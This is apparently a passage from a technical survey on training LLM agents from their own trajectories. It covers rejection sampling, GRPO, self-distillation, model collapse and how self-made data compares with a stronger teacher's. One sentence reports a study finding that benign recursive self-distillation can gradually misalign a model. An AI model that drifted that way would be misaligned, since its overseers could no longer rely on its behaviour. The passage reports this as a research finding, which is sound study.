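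A 2026 project shows the cycle on much longer runs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, trained agents to explore an unfamiliar website before receiving any task and to write a guide to it. The reward for a guide was the improvement it brought on questions about the site:

$$R=\text{success with the guide}-\text{success without it}.$$

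The agents first imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose selected explorations averaged 375 steps. They then went through two rounds of rejection sampling on their own explorations. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on WebWalker, a set of questions about websites.

| Stage | Qwen3-30B | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 22.0 | 16.3 |
| Guide written after imitating Gemini | 38.2 | 28.6 |
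| Guide written after self-training | 40.9 | 37.5 |

Qwen did better with its own final guide than with one by Gemini (29.9%). But imitating Gemini accounted for 16 of Qwen's 19 points and 12 of Seed's 21. In both models, the first round of self-training clearly helped, while the second added little or made scores fluctuate.

### Learning from failures as well

Rejection sampling uses failures only to decide what to discard. The policy gradient can use them directly if training subtracts the success rate from each reward:

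$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(\tau)-p)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The average gradient is the same as before, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own rollouts. But failures now affect training too. At a success rate of 25%, a success has a weight of 0.75 and makes its trajectory more likely, while a failure has a weight of −0.25 and makes its trajectory less likely.

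GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a widely used method that estimates this from a group of rollouts on one task. If the rewards in the group are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

When two of eight rollouts succeed, GRPO gives each success a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. When only one succeeds, its weight rises to 2.65, so a rare success affects training more than a common one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero. For a task with a 5% success rate, only about a third of groups of eight contain both successes and failures and therefore have nonzero weights.

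Training that keeps lowering the probability of failures can ruin the model, because their log-probability can fall without limit. The log-probability of a success can't rise above zero, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives as the reason that training only on successes is stable. Failures can also help indirectly. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, a successor to STaR that also trains a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, and reports gains of 4% to 17% on code and math.

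### What online reinforcement learning adds, and its cost

GRPO is an online method, so the model generates new rollouts after every small update. Rejection sampling usually generates one large batch and trains on it for a long time. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two on counting problems with a single numerical answer. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B on the same 100 problems, with the same verifier and 19,200 rollouts each.

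The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems. Rejection sampling raised this to 69.6% and GRPO to 78.8%. The difference between the two methods came mostly from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of these, the model trained by rejection sampling did no better, and the model trained with GRPO solved 58%. Hard problems made up a third of the training set but accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that rejection sampling kept.

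Chaudhry then tested whether repeating the cycle would close the gap with GRPO. On a subset of 73 problems that the model sometimes solved, it scored 66.9% after one round of rejection sampling, 70.1% after three rounds, and 77.8% after GRPO. Drawing new samples from the improving model therefore recovered about 30% of GRPO's advantage over a single round. The rest may come from learning from failures, or from refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three.

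Earlier evidence was more favorable to rejection sampling. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on successes was competitive with GRPO, whose main advantage came from ignoring problems with no correct solutions. For agents, however, *Agent Q* (2024) reported that fine-tuning on filtered trajectories tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning. Neither Chaudhry's counting problems nor the reasoning tasks in *A Minimalist Approach* require tools, so those results don't establish which method is better for agents.

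With equal numbers of rollouts, online training is more demanding than rejection sampling, mostly because the developer has to run the agent, its environments and the training together, and each update has to wait for new results. With rejection sampling, the developer can collect trajectories at any pace, store them and reuse them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues decided against GRPO because each exploration took hundreds of steps, and because scoring a single guide required a second agent to attempt many questions.

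Many developers combine the methods. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started with rejection sampling, which taught the agent to interact correctly with its environment, and then ran more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The final agent solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) also used the methods in the reverse order. Its developers call reinforcement learning "an expensive way to scale" reasoning, so they used a model trained that way to generate about a million filtered examples, trained a fresh model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning with that model.

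### Self-distillation: one model as teacher and student

A trajectory's success or failure doesn't show which of its steps were responsible. A stronger teacher could evaluate every token, but a model can also evaluate its own tokens if it is given extra information. In self-distillation, the student attempts a task normally. The teacher is the same model, or a slightly older copy, with a solution or feedback added to its prompt. The teacher computes its own probabilities for each next token in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

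If $x$ is the task, $y$ the student's attempt and $f$ the extra information, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training treats the second distribution as fixed, so the teacher doesn't drift toward the student. This is distillation in Hinton's original sense.

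In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers up to $n$, but its answer wrongly includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the same model's predictions disagree with the part of the answer that contains the mistake, even though it hasn't seen a correct solution.

On programming problems with feedback such as error messages, Hübotter and colleagues reached 48.8% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When the environment reported only success or failure, they showed the teacher one of the model's successful attempts instead. This approach averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool calls, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

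*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives the teacher a reference solution. As *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out, the teacher's advantage then comes from seeing the solution rather than from being a larger model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents self-distillation as an alternative when a stronger teacher is unavailable or too expensive.

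### An agent experiment with self-distillation

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, found that a straightforward form of self-distillation left the agent worse than it was before training. They gave the teacher a complete successful trajectory, which another model had produced for the same task, and had it judge each of the student's actions. Because the teacher had access to the demonstration's next steps, it rewarded actions that matched them even when they made no sense at that point in the student's own run.

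Their method, HINT, removes the demonstration. After a run ends, the model reads the whole trajectory and its outcome, and writes a short diagnosis of each step that went wrong. The teacher receives only the history up to that step, the environment's immediate response, the final outcome and the diagnosis. In one customer-service run, the agent made up a customer's details and used them to look up an account, and the tool reported that no such user existed. A teacher given only this response identified the made-up details as the mistake, but with the diagnosis it identified the earlier decision to use that tool.

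Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 500 online-store customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and tested them on 115 others. They also tested these models on 50 airline tasks without further training, and trained separate agents on WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training method | 4B, store | 4B, airline | 4B, WebShop | 30B, store | 30B, airline | 30B, WebShop |
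|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| Teacher sees a demonstration | 22.5 | 8.5 | 17.4 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| Teacher sees the environment's reply | 30.4 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected actions | 29.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Diagnoses turned into a reward per step | 31.4 | 17.5 | 60.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
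| GRPO | 33.2 | 17.8 | 65.0 | 47.9 | 33.1 | 76.3 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 19.6 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 35.8 | 79.9 |

HINT's lead over GRPO is small, particularly on the store and airline tasks, which have few test cases. The reduction in compute is clearer, since HINT used one rollout per task instead of GRPO's eight and took 4.87 GPU-hours instead of 9.60 to train the 4B model on the store tasks. GPU time fell less than the number of rollouts because HINT also has to write the diagnoses and run the teacher. HINT can learn from a single failed run, whereas GRPO needs a group with both successes and failures.

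About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty. This hurt the version that imitated the model's corrected actions, because the bad corrections became training targets. In HINT, a bad diagnosis only shifts the teacher's probabilities for that step. A model may be able to learn to write useful feedback. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write lessons from an agent's runs, and the lessons improved the agent on most task types held out from training.

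### What goes wrong over many rounds

Gains usually shrink after the first round or two. The derivation predicts this, because the model already succeeds at most of the tasks that supply its data. The model can also lose methods that work. In the online-store example, browsing categories succeeded 1% of the time, so there would be an 85% chance that none of 16 rollouts succeeded that way. Training on the other successes would then make browsing even rarer.

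Variety can disappear even when no method is better than another. Suppose two methods always work, the model starts by using each half the time, and every round trains it to imitate $n$ new runs perfectly. Chance differences in each sample carry over to the next round. The expected probability that two runs use different methods shrinks each round by a factor of

$$1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

With 10 runs per round, it falls from 50% to 17% after ten rounds. If the developer trains on the runs from every round so far, it falls only to 43%.

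Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the general form of this problem model collapse, in which models that train on their own outputs gradually lose the original distribution, starting with its rarest parts. *Success Can Still Fail* (Ng and Dodgson, 2026) also summarizes the main reply, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who proved for linear regression that errors stay bounded if each round keeps the original data and all later synthetic data. A filter adds information from outside the model, because the environment determines which attempts succeed, but it can also reduce variety by favoring one kind of output. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proposes discarding solutions that the model is already likely to produce, or penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point.

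Ng and Dodgson tested how well these protections work for an agent that cleans up files. A run succeeded if it deleted at least 5% of the disposable files, left the protected ones alone and kept the system usable. Each round trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B afresh on up to three recent collections of successes and 500 examples that never changed. They compared four versions of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\log p_i+\lambda K,$$

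where $p_i$ is the model's probability for recorded token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens and $K$ is the average KL divergence between the original model and the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning sets $w_i=1$ and $\lambda=0$. Setting $w_i=p_i$ reduces the influence of unlikely tokens, and setting $\lambda=0.1$ anchors the model to its original behavior.

| Training method | Success after round 6 (%) | Success after round 10 (%) |
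|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | stopped between rounds 6 and 8 |
| With the anchor | 3.0 | stopped between rounds 6 and 8 |
| With less weight on unlikely tokens | 22.2 | 40.8 (two of three runs) |
| With both changes | 61.5 | 92.3 |

The first two methods stopped because their agents no longer produced enough successes to train on, even though they had learned only from verified successes. Filtering and keeping some old examples didn't prevent the collapse. Unlikely tokens normally have the strongest effect on training, so oddities in a few successful runs may have made the model worse.

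Much of the data from the third method was still useful. When Ng and Dodgson trained the original model on the round-6 data with both changes, success rose from 22.2% to 66.8%. With the same changes, success reached only 29.3% on data from ordinary fine-tuning, so that data had deteriorated as well. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and an earlier project with larger datasets had improved its results with ordinary fine-tuning.

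A high success rate can also hide a loss of variety. In one run that switched to the fourth method partway through, successes rose from 80 to 187 out of 200 between two rounds, while the number of different cleanup scripts fell from 190 to 22. Relying on a few scripts does no harm on these tests, but it could leave the agent with no alternative if those scripts fail on a system that is set up differently.

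The cycle also reinforces errors that the verifier misses. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, much worse. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that repeated self-distillation can gradually misalign a model even when the training data looks harmless.

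### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If training only makes existing successes more likely, a self-trained model should never solve anything that the original model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew. Within 128 attempts on one math benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

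For example, suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on four fifths of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 72% of them on average, compared with 5% for the original. With 128 attempts, the original would solve about 99.9% and the trained model only 80%.

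Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school math problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that distillation from a stronger teacher, unlike reinforcement learning, could add new ways of reasoning. Chaudhry's newer experiment supports the finding about reinforcement learning. Within 64 attempts, the original model solved 98.0% of 100 problems, and the models trained with GRPO solved 95.7% to 96.7%. GRPO had therefore made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve.

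*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting limits, but *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that those limits remain "largely unbreached." Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that interacting with an environment over several steps might take a model past them.

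Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested that suggestion in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. Some HotpotQA questions require two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must find the director's name before searching for the person. One version of the agent trained with GRPO on 200 questions, and another imitated expert trajectories for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each type the agents solved within 64 attempts.

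| Type of question | Original model | Imitating experts | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Math, without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |

On questions that needed searches in sequence, the GRPO agent solved five that the original model never solved, and failed on one that the original solved. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for Zhai, Shao and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning can expand what an agent is able to do. The evidence that GRPO does better than imitation is stronger. The GRPO agent solved nine questions that the imitating agent didn't, and failed on one that the imitating agent solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

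Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 about half the time. Zhai, Shao and colleagues' own analysis suggests that GRPO mostly favored strategies the original model already had, and that the agent improved more at using what it found than at choosing what to search for.

For long tasks, the difference between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably matters less in practice. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.1%, so 16 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter tasks raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the success rate on the long task rises to 35%, even though the agent could already do every step before training.

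## Self-made trajectories compared with a stronger model's

A developer who can collect successful trajectories from both the student and a stronger model has to choose which to train on. Few published experiments change only which model generated the trajectories. Most also change the tasks, the amount of data or the harness, and these can matter more than the source of the trajectories.

### Adding a student's own runs to GPT-4o's and Claude's

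Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close to a controlled comparison of self-made and stronger-model trajectories in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They built 2,438 programming tasks from real GitHub issues and collected 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these raised its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, from 3.0% to 15.3%.

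The trained student then attempted every task six times and succeeded 868 times, in about 6% of its attempts. When Pan and colleagues trained the original model on the 868 and the 491 together, it scored only 8.7%. The drop from 15.3% is about 2.5 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. It is also surprising, because imitating its own successes shouldn't make a model worse. The student still got stuck repeating an action in 18% of its test runs, and some of its successful runs may have contained such loops too.

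A second experiment used no teacher. The model worked in MoatlessTools, a harness that leads it through fixed stages. In each of two rounds, it made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks and trained on its successes. A 7B model rose from 7.0% to 10.0% on SWE-bench Lite, and the 32B model from 19.0% to 19.7%, a difference of two problems. But changing the harness helped the 32B model more than training on GPT-4o's and Claude's trajectories did, since the untrained model in MoatlessTools had already beaten the trained one in the freer harness.

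The student's own runs were more useful for training a verifier. Pan and colleagues trained one to pick the best of several attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. When it was trained on both the student's and the closed models' runs, its picks from eight attempts solved 27% of the problems. With only the closed models' runs, this figure leveled off at around 22%, presumably because a verifier needs training examples of the kinds of mistakes it will have to catch.

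### The strongest of five teachers was the worst

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied the teacher, training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each of five models. The table gives the students' success rates in percent. TBLite is a set of 100 command-line tasks similar to those in Terminal-Bench.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 problems) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
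|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five models on these benchmarks, but students trained on its trajectories scored lowest on all three. One reason may be that its reasoning is hidden, since removing GLM's reasoning lowered a student's score by 18 points in the SERA experiments. GPT-5.3-Codex may also solve tasks in fewer steps, which could make its trajectories less useful for training. Raoof and colleagues found that discarding trajectories with fewer than five turns improved the students, even with the same number of training tokens.

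The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher. With one teacher and 95 task sources, the students' SWE-bench scores ranged from 0% to 32%.

### GLM-4.6 trained on its own runs and on Claude's

*daVinci-Agency* reports the most striking result in favor of self-made data. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 239 of the model's own trajectories and, separately, on three existing datasets written mostly by Claude models. Scores are in percent.

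| Author and tasks | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 60.8 | 44.1 |
| GLM-4.6, series of related pull requests | 239 | 63.2 | 47.5 |
| GLM-4.6, single pull requests | 2,786 | 16.6 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planted bugs (SWE-smith) | 66,000 | 40.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and others (CC-Bench) | 260 | 61.8 | 43.6 |
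| Claude and others, coding questions (CodeAgent) | 59,939 | 18.4 | 28.1 |

Fine-tuning on the 239 trajectories worked better than fine-tuning on 66,000 from Claude, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote them. Fine-tuning on GLM-4.6's own trajectories on single pull requests hurt performance almost as much as the worst of the other datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wasn't a stronger teacher, because it performs about as well on SWE-bench Verified as GLM-4.5-Air, which scores well below GLM-4.6.

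The same trajectories raised GLM-4.6's average by 3.4 points, but raised the averages of two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters by only 1.2 points each. This fits the idea that a model learns most easily from its own text, but GLM-4.6 is also the largest and strongest of the three and may have been better able to use long examples. About four fifths of GLM-4.6's gain came from two small benchmarks, Toolathlon and SciCode.

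### Why a stronger model's text can be harder to learn from

Self-made successes are never far from what the model already does. Rejection sampling trains the model toward $q$, its own distribution $\pi$ restricted to successful trajectories. The KL divergence from this target to the model is

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}=\log\frac{1}{p},$$

because every successful trajectory is exactly $1/p$ times as likely under $q$ as under $\pi$. At a success rate of 25% the divergence is 1.4, and at 5% it is 3.0, however long the trajectories are.

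A teacher's text has no such limit, because its differences from the student's add up over the tokens. If teacher and student diverge by an average of 0.1 per token, the total for a trajectory with 7,700 written tokens is 770. Much of this total reflects the teacher's phrasing rather than the task, as it did in Ishmam and Marino's rewritten steps.

A teacher may also rely on knowledge that the student lacks. GPT-4 answered more HotpotQA questions from memory than by searching, so in its search trajectories it could sometimes look up an answer it already suspected. A student that imitates this without the same knowledge may learn to guess names. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise point to published exceptions to the intuition that a stronger teacher is always better.

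Finally, a good teacher rarely makes the mistakes that a weak student does, so its trajectories contain few examples of recovering from them. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) measured how much this matters in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the student with written guidance in its prompt, so the two didn't differ in size or writing style. People drafted the guidance for two of the four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 refined it.

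Each training example had two parts, the history of earlier steps and the action being written, and either the teacher or the student could supply each part. In every case, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the tokens of the action. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in percent.

| Who wrote the history | Who wrote the action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
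|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 17.2 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Student | Student | 74.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 58.9 |

Across three models and four benchmarks, pairing a student's history with a teacher's action gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases. Using the student for both gave the lowest in all 12. In this student-only version, Gao and colleagues trained on the student's text whether or not the run succeeded, so it isn't rejection sampling.

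The student's histories contained an uncorrected mistake in 83% to 85% of the examples, compared with 14% to 19% for the teacher's histories, so the teacher's actions showed the student how to fix a mistake far more often. But the teacher was less able to help once the student had begun to write a bad action. When the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of its command, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% to 56% for Qwen3-8B.

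Gao and colleagues also started the trained Qwen3-14B agents from histories in which the untrained model had already gone wrong. The agent trained on student histories and teacher actions recovered most often. Those trained on teacher histories finished these tasks about as rarely as the agent trained on student histories and student actions, although they did better when starting from the beginning.

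Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*. Having a teacher write whole responses at points along the student's own trajectories substantially outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and token-by-token distillation on reasoning and agent tasks. STeP similarly corrects a small agent's mistakes.

### Does self-made data prevent forgetting?

Fine-tuning on new tasks can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem in STeP by retraining the original model on all the data instead of continuing from the partly trained agent.

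Training on self-made trajectories should cause less forgetting than training on GPT-4's, because the largest updates come from tokens to which the model gave low probability, and the model's own text contains fewer of them. A smaller change in behavior on the training tasks should leave more of the model's other behavior intact.

The GLM-4.6 experiments support this only weakly. On DS-1000, the untuned model scored 52.2%. It scored 52.6% after training on 239 of its own trajectories and 30.8% after training on CodeAgent's 59,939. But it also scored 52.6% after training on 260 trajectories from Claude, Kimi and other models, and only 39.6% after training on 2,786 of its own trajectories on single pull requests. Here, the amount of training predicts the drop in score better than which model produced the trajectories.

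The $\log(1/p)$ formula describes the ideal target, which a few thousand samples only roughly approximate. Training on them repeatedly can teach the model accidental features of those runs. This may be why Ng and Dodgson's file-cleaning agent collapsed.

### When the student never succeeds

As $p$ approaches zero, $\log(1/p)$ grows without limit, and at zero the student has no successes of its own to train on. A teacher can supply a success that the student would almost never find.

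Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped Qwen3-8B much more after it had trained on a stronger model's trajectories. The original model solved 5.3% of their 100 SWE-bench problems and 1.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. Reinforcement learning without a teacher left it at 1.0% and 1.9%. When the model first trained on GLM-4.7's trajectories, it reached 23.7% and 6.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 35.7% and 13.5%.

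A larger model may not need that help. DeepSWE started from Qwen3-32B, which already solved about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, and reached 42.2% with reinforcement learning alone. But its skills were narrow. Raoof and colleagues found that two Qwen3-32B models trained only by reinforcement learning on coding tasks averaged about 27% across seven agent benchmarks, compared with 22.8% for the original model. Their own version, trained on 100,000 GLM-4.7 trajectories, averaged 44.8%. It was also trained on far more data and a wider range of tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the teacher alone.

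### Which successes are cheaper?

A weak model's rollouts are cheap but mostly fail. Let $c_S$ and $c_T$ be the price of the student's and the teacher's tokens for one rollout, $p_S$ and $p_T$ their success rates, and $e$ the cost of running the environment and the verifier once. The student's successes are cheaper when

$$\frac{c_S+e}{p_S}<\frac{c_T+e}{p_T},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_S>p_T\,\frac{c_S+e}{c_T+e}.$$

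Kimi K3, for example, has a success rate of about 26% on Zhang and colleagues' Marathoner tasks. Suppose a rollout costs $2.00 in tokens for Kimi K3 and $0.20 for the student, and the student succeeds 5% of the time.

| | Teacher, $p=26\%$ | Student, $p=5\%$ | Success rate at which the student breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per success, tokens only | $7.69 | $4.00 | 2.6% |
| Cost per success with $1.00 of machine time per rollout | $11.54 | $24.00 | 10.4% |

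The cost of the machines that run the environment can outweigh the savings from generating trajectories with the student instead of a stronger teacher. A strong teacher is therefore the better choice when the environment is expensive to run, while the student is better for cheap environments such as text simulations.

The calculation treats all successes as equally useful, but a weak model's successes come disproportionately from easy tasks. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested whether cheap data is better once training results are taken into account. They used math problems, where the environment costs nothing. Generating a token takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters $P$, so with solutions of equal length, the same budget buys

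$$S_{\text{weak}}=\frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

samples per problem. Gemma2-9B could attempt each problem three times for every attempt by Gemma2-27B. If the larger model solves a problem 40% of the time, the smaller one needs a success rate of only about 16% to have the same chance of at least one success.

When the stronger model made one attempt at each problem in the MATH dataset and the smaller model made three, the smaller model's data covered 11% more problems and contained 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. It also had a 7% higher rate of false positives, which are solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. When the stronger model made 10 attempts and the smaller model made 30, the smaller model's advantage in coverage shrank to 6%.

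The smaller model's data took less compute to generate and still produced better models. Gemma2-9B learned more from its own solutions than from the 27B model's, and even Gemma2-27B learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier work in which self-made data did worse had used more compute for the stronger model. AutoAct's comparison of 7B and 70B models has the same limitation, since each of the larger model's trajectories took about ten times as much compute.

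The result may not carry over to agents, because weak and strong agents don't necessarily write solutions of equal length. Pan and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got stuck repeating the same action in 29% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, and every extra step makes the history longer, so it takes more compute to reread.

Collecting more attempts at the same tasks also has limits. When Raoof and colleagues expanded a dataset from about 32,000 to 100,000 trajectories by adding rollouts per task, scores didn't improve measurably. Scores kept rising when the larger dataset instead contained rewritten versions of the tasks. The SERA experiments are more favorable to cheap data, but both of their GLM teachers were stronger than the student, so whether an agent's own data is better at equal cost remains open.

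### A short start with a teacher, then practice

A common compromise is to train the model on a small set of teacher trajectories to get its success rate above zero, then let it learn from its own attempts. *VSearcher* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web.

Qwen2.5-72B wrote a simple question about each of a set of obscure Wikidata entries. It then repeatedly replaced a name in the question with a little-known fact about it, and finally replaced another name with a picture. Gemini 3 Pro attempted the questions with up to 30 tool calls, and Qwen2.5-72B judged its answers. This left 1,301 successful trajectories for fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B, which was then trained with GRPO on 1,000 more questions, with eight attempts at each.

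| Benchmark | Student before training (%) | VSearcher (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | 39.1 | 47.2 | 59.0 | 41% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 24.8 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 59% |
| MM-BrowseComp | 5.7 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 10% |
| SimpleVQA | 45.5 | 46.6 | 64.1 | 6% |
| MM-SearchExam | 4.4 | 19.3 | 23.8 | 77% |

The student came closest to Gemini on MM-SearchExam, which Zhang and colleagues built with the same method as their training questions. It hardly improved on SimpleVQA, which tests factual knowledge. Accuracy rose after each stage of training, but the researchers didn't compare VSearcher with a version trained without Gemini's trajectories, so it is unclear how much of the final score depended on them.

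Two other experiments support this order of training. Gao and colleagues got the best results when they used examples written entirely by the teacher early in training and examples written entirely by the student late. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning worked best when it started from a moderately trained model, so the initial training doesn't have to use as much teacher data as the developer can get.

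The compromise reduces the number of teacher trajectories from the 40,820 used for Marathoner to 1,301, but the developer still depends on the teacher. VSearcher's first successful behaviors came from Gemini, and later practice strengthened whatever worked.

### How independent are the self-made pipelines?

The next table shows where the training data for six systems came from. The last column covers both deliberate training on a closed model's output and what the student may have learned before the project began.

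| System | Author of the tasks | Author of the actions | Author of the reasoning | Judge of success | Had the student learned from a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAct | Student, from a few human examples | Student | Student | Match with the student's own recorded answers | Unknown |
| A3T | Existing datasets | GPT-3.5 in round 0, then the student and random choice | GPT-3.5 in round 0 and for random actions, otherwise the student | The simulator's reward | Yes, GPT-3.5 |
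| NNetNav (self-training run) | Student | Student | Student | Student, with another prompt | Unknown |
| Patel and colleagues | WebArena's authors, and the student for made-up tasks | Student | Student | The student's own admissions of failure, and website errors | Unknown |
| *daVinci-Agency* | An unnamed language model, from human pull requests | Student (GLM-4.6) | Student | Student, by comparison with the human solution | Unknown |
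| VSearcher | Qwen2.5-72B, from Wikipedia | Gemini 3 Pro, then the student | Gemini 3 Pro, then the student | Qwen2.5-72B | Yes, Gemini 3 Pro |

No other language model contributed to the training data in AutoAct, NNetNav's self-training run, or the work of Patel and colleagues. Patel and colleagues used GPT-4 only to produce reference runs for measuring the quality of the finished agent's trajectories.

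In *daVinci-Agency*, GLM-4.6 is trained on trajectories it generated itself. The paper attributes the gains solely to the model's own exploration on well-chosen tasks, without a superior teacher, but the model that wrote the task descriptions saw the human solution, and so did the judge whose feedback GLM-4.6 used to revise its work. The Qwen3 models trained on the same data did have a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6.

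The "unknown" entries are hard to resolve because developers of open-weight models publish little about their training data. Raoof and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V4, whose paper has more than 50 pages on design and training but only two paragraphs on the data. A student may have learned from GPT-4's or Claude's text before it wrote its first trajectory, either because its developer trained it on such text or because the text was on the web. In that case, even a model that writes, attempts and judges all its own tasks may be practicing skills it learned from a closed model.
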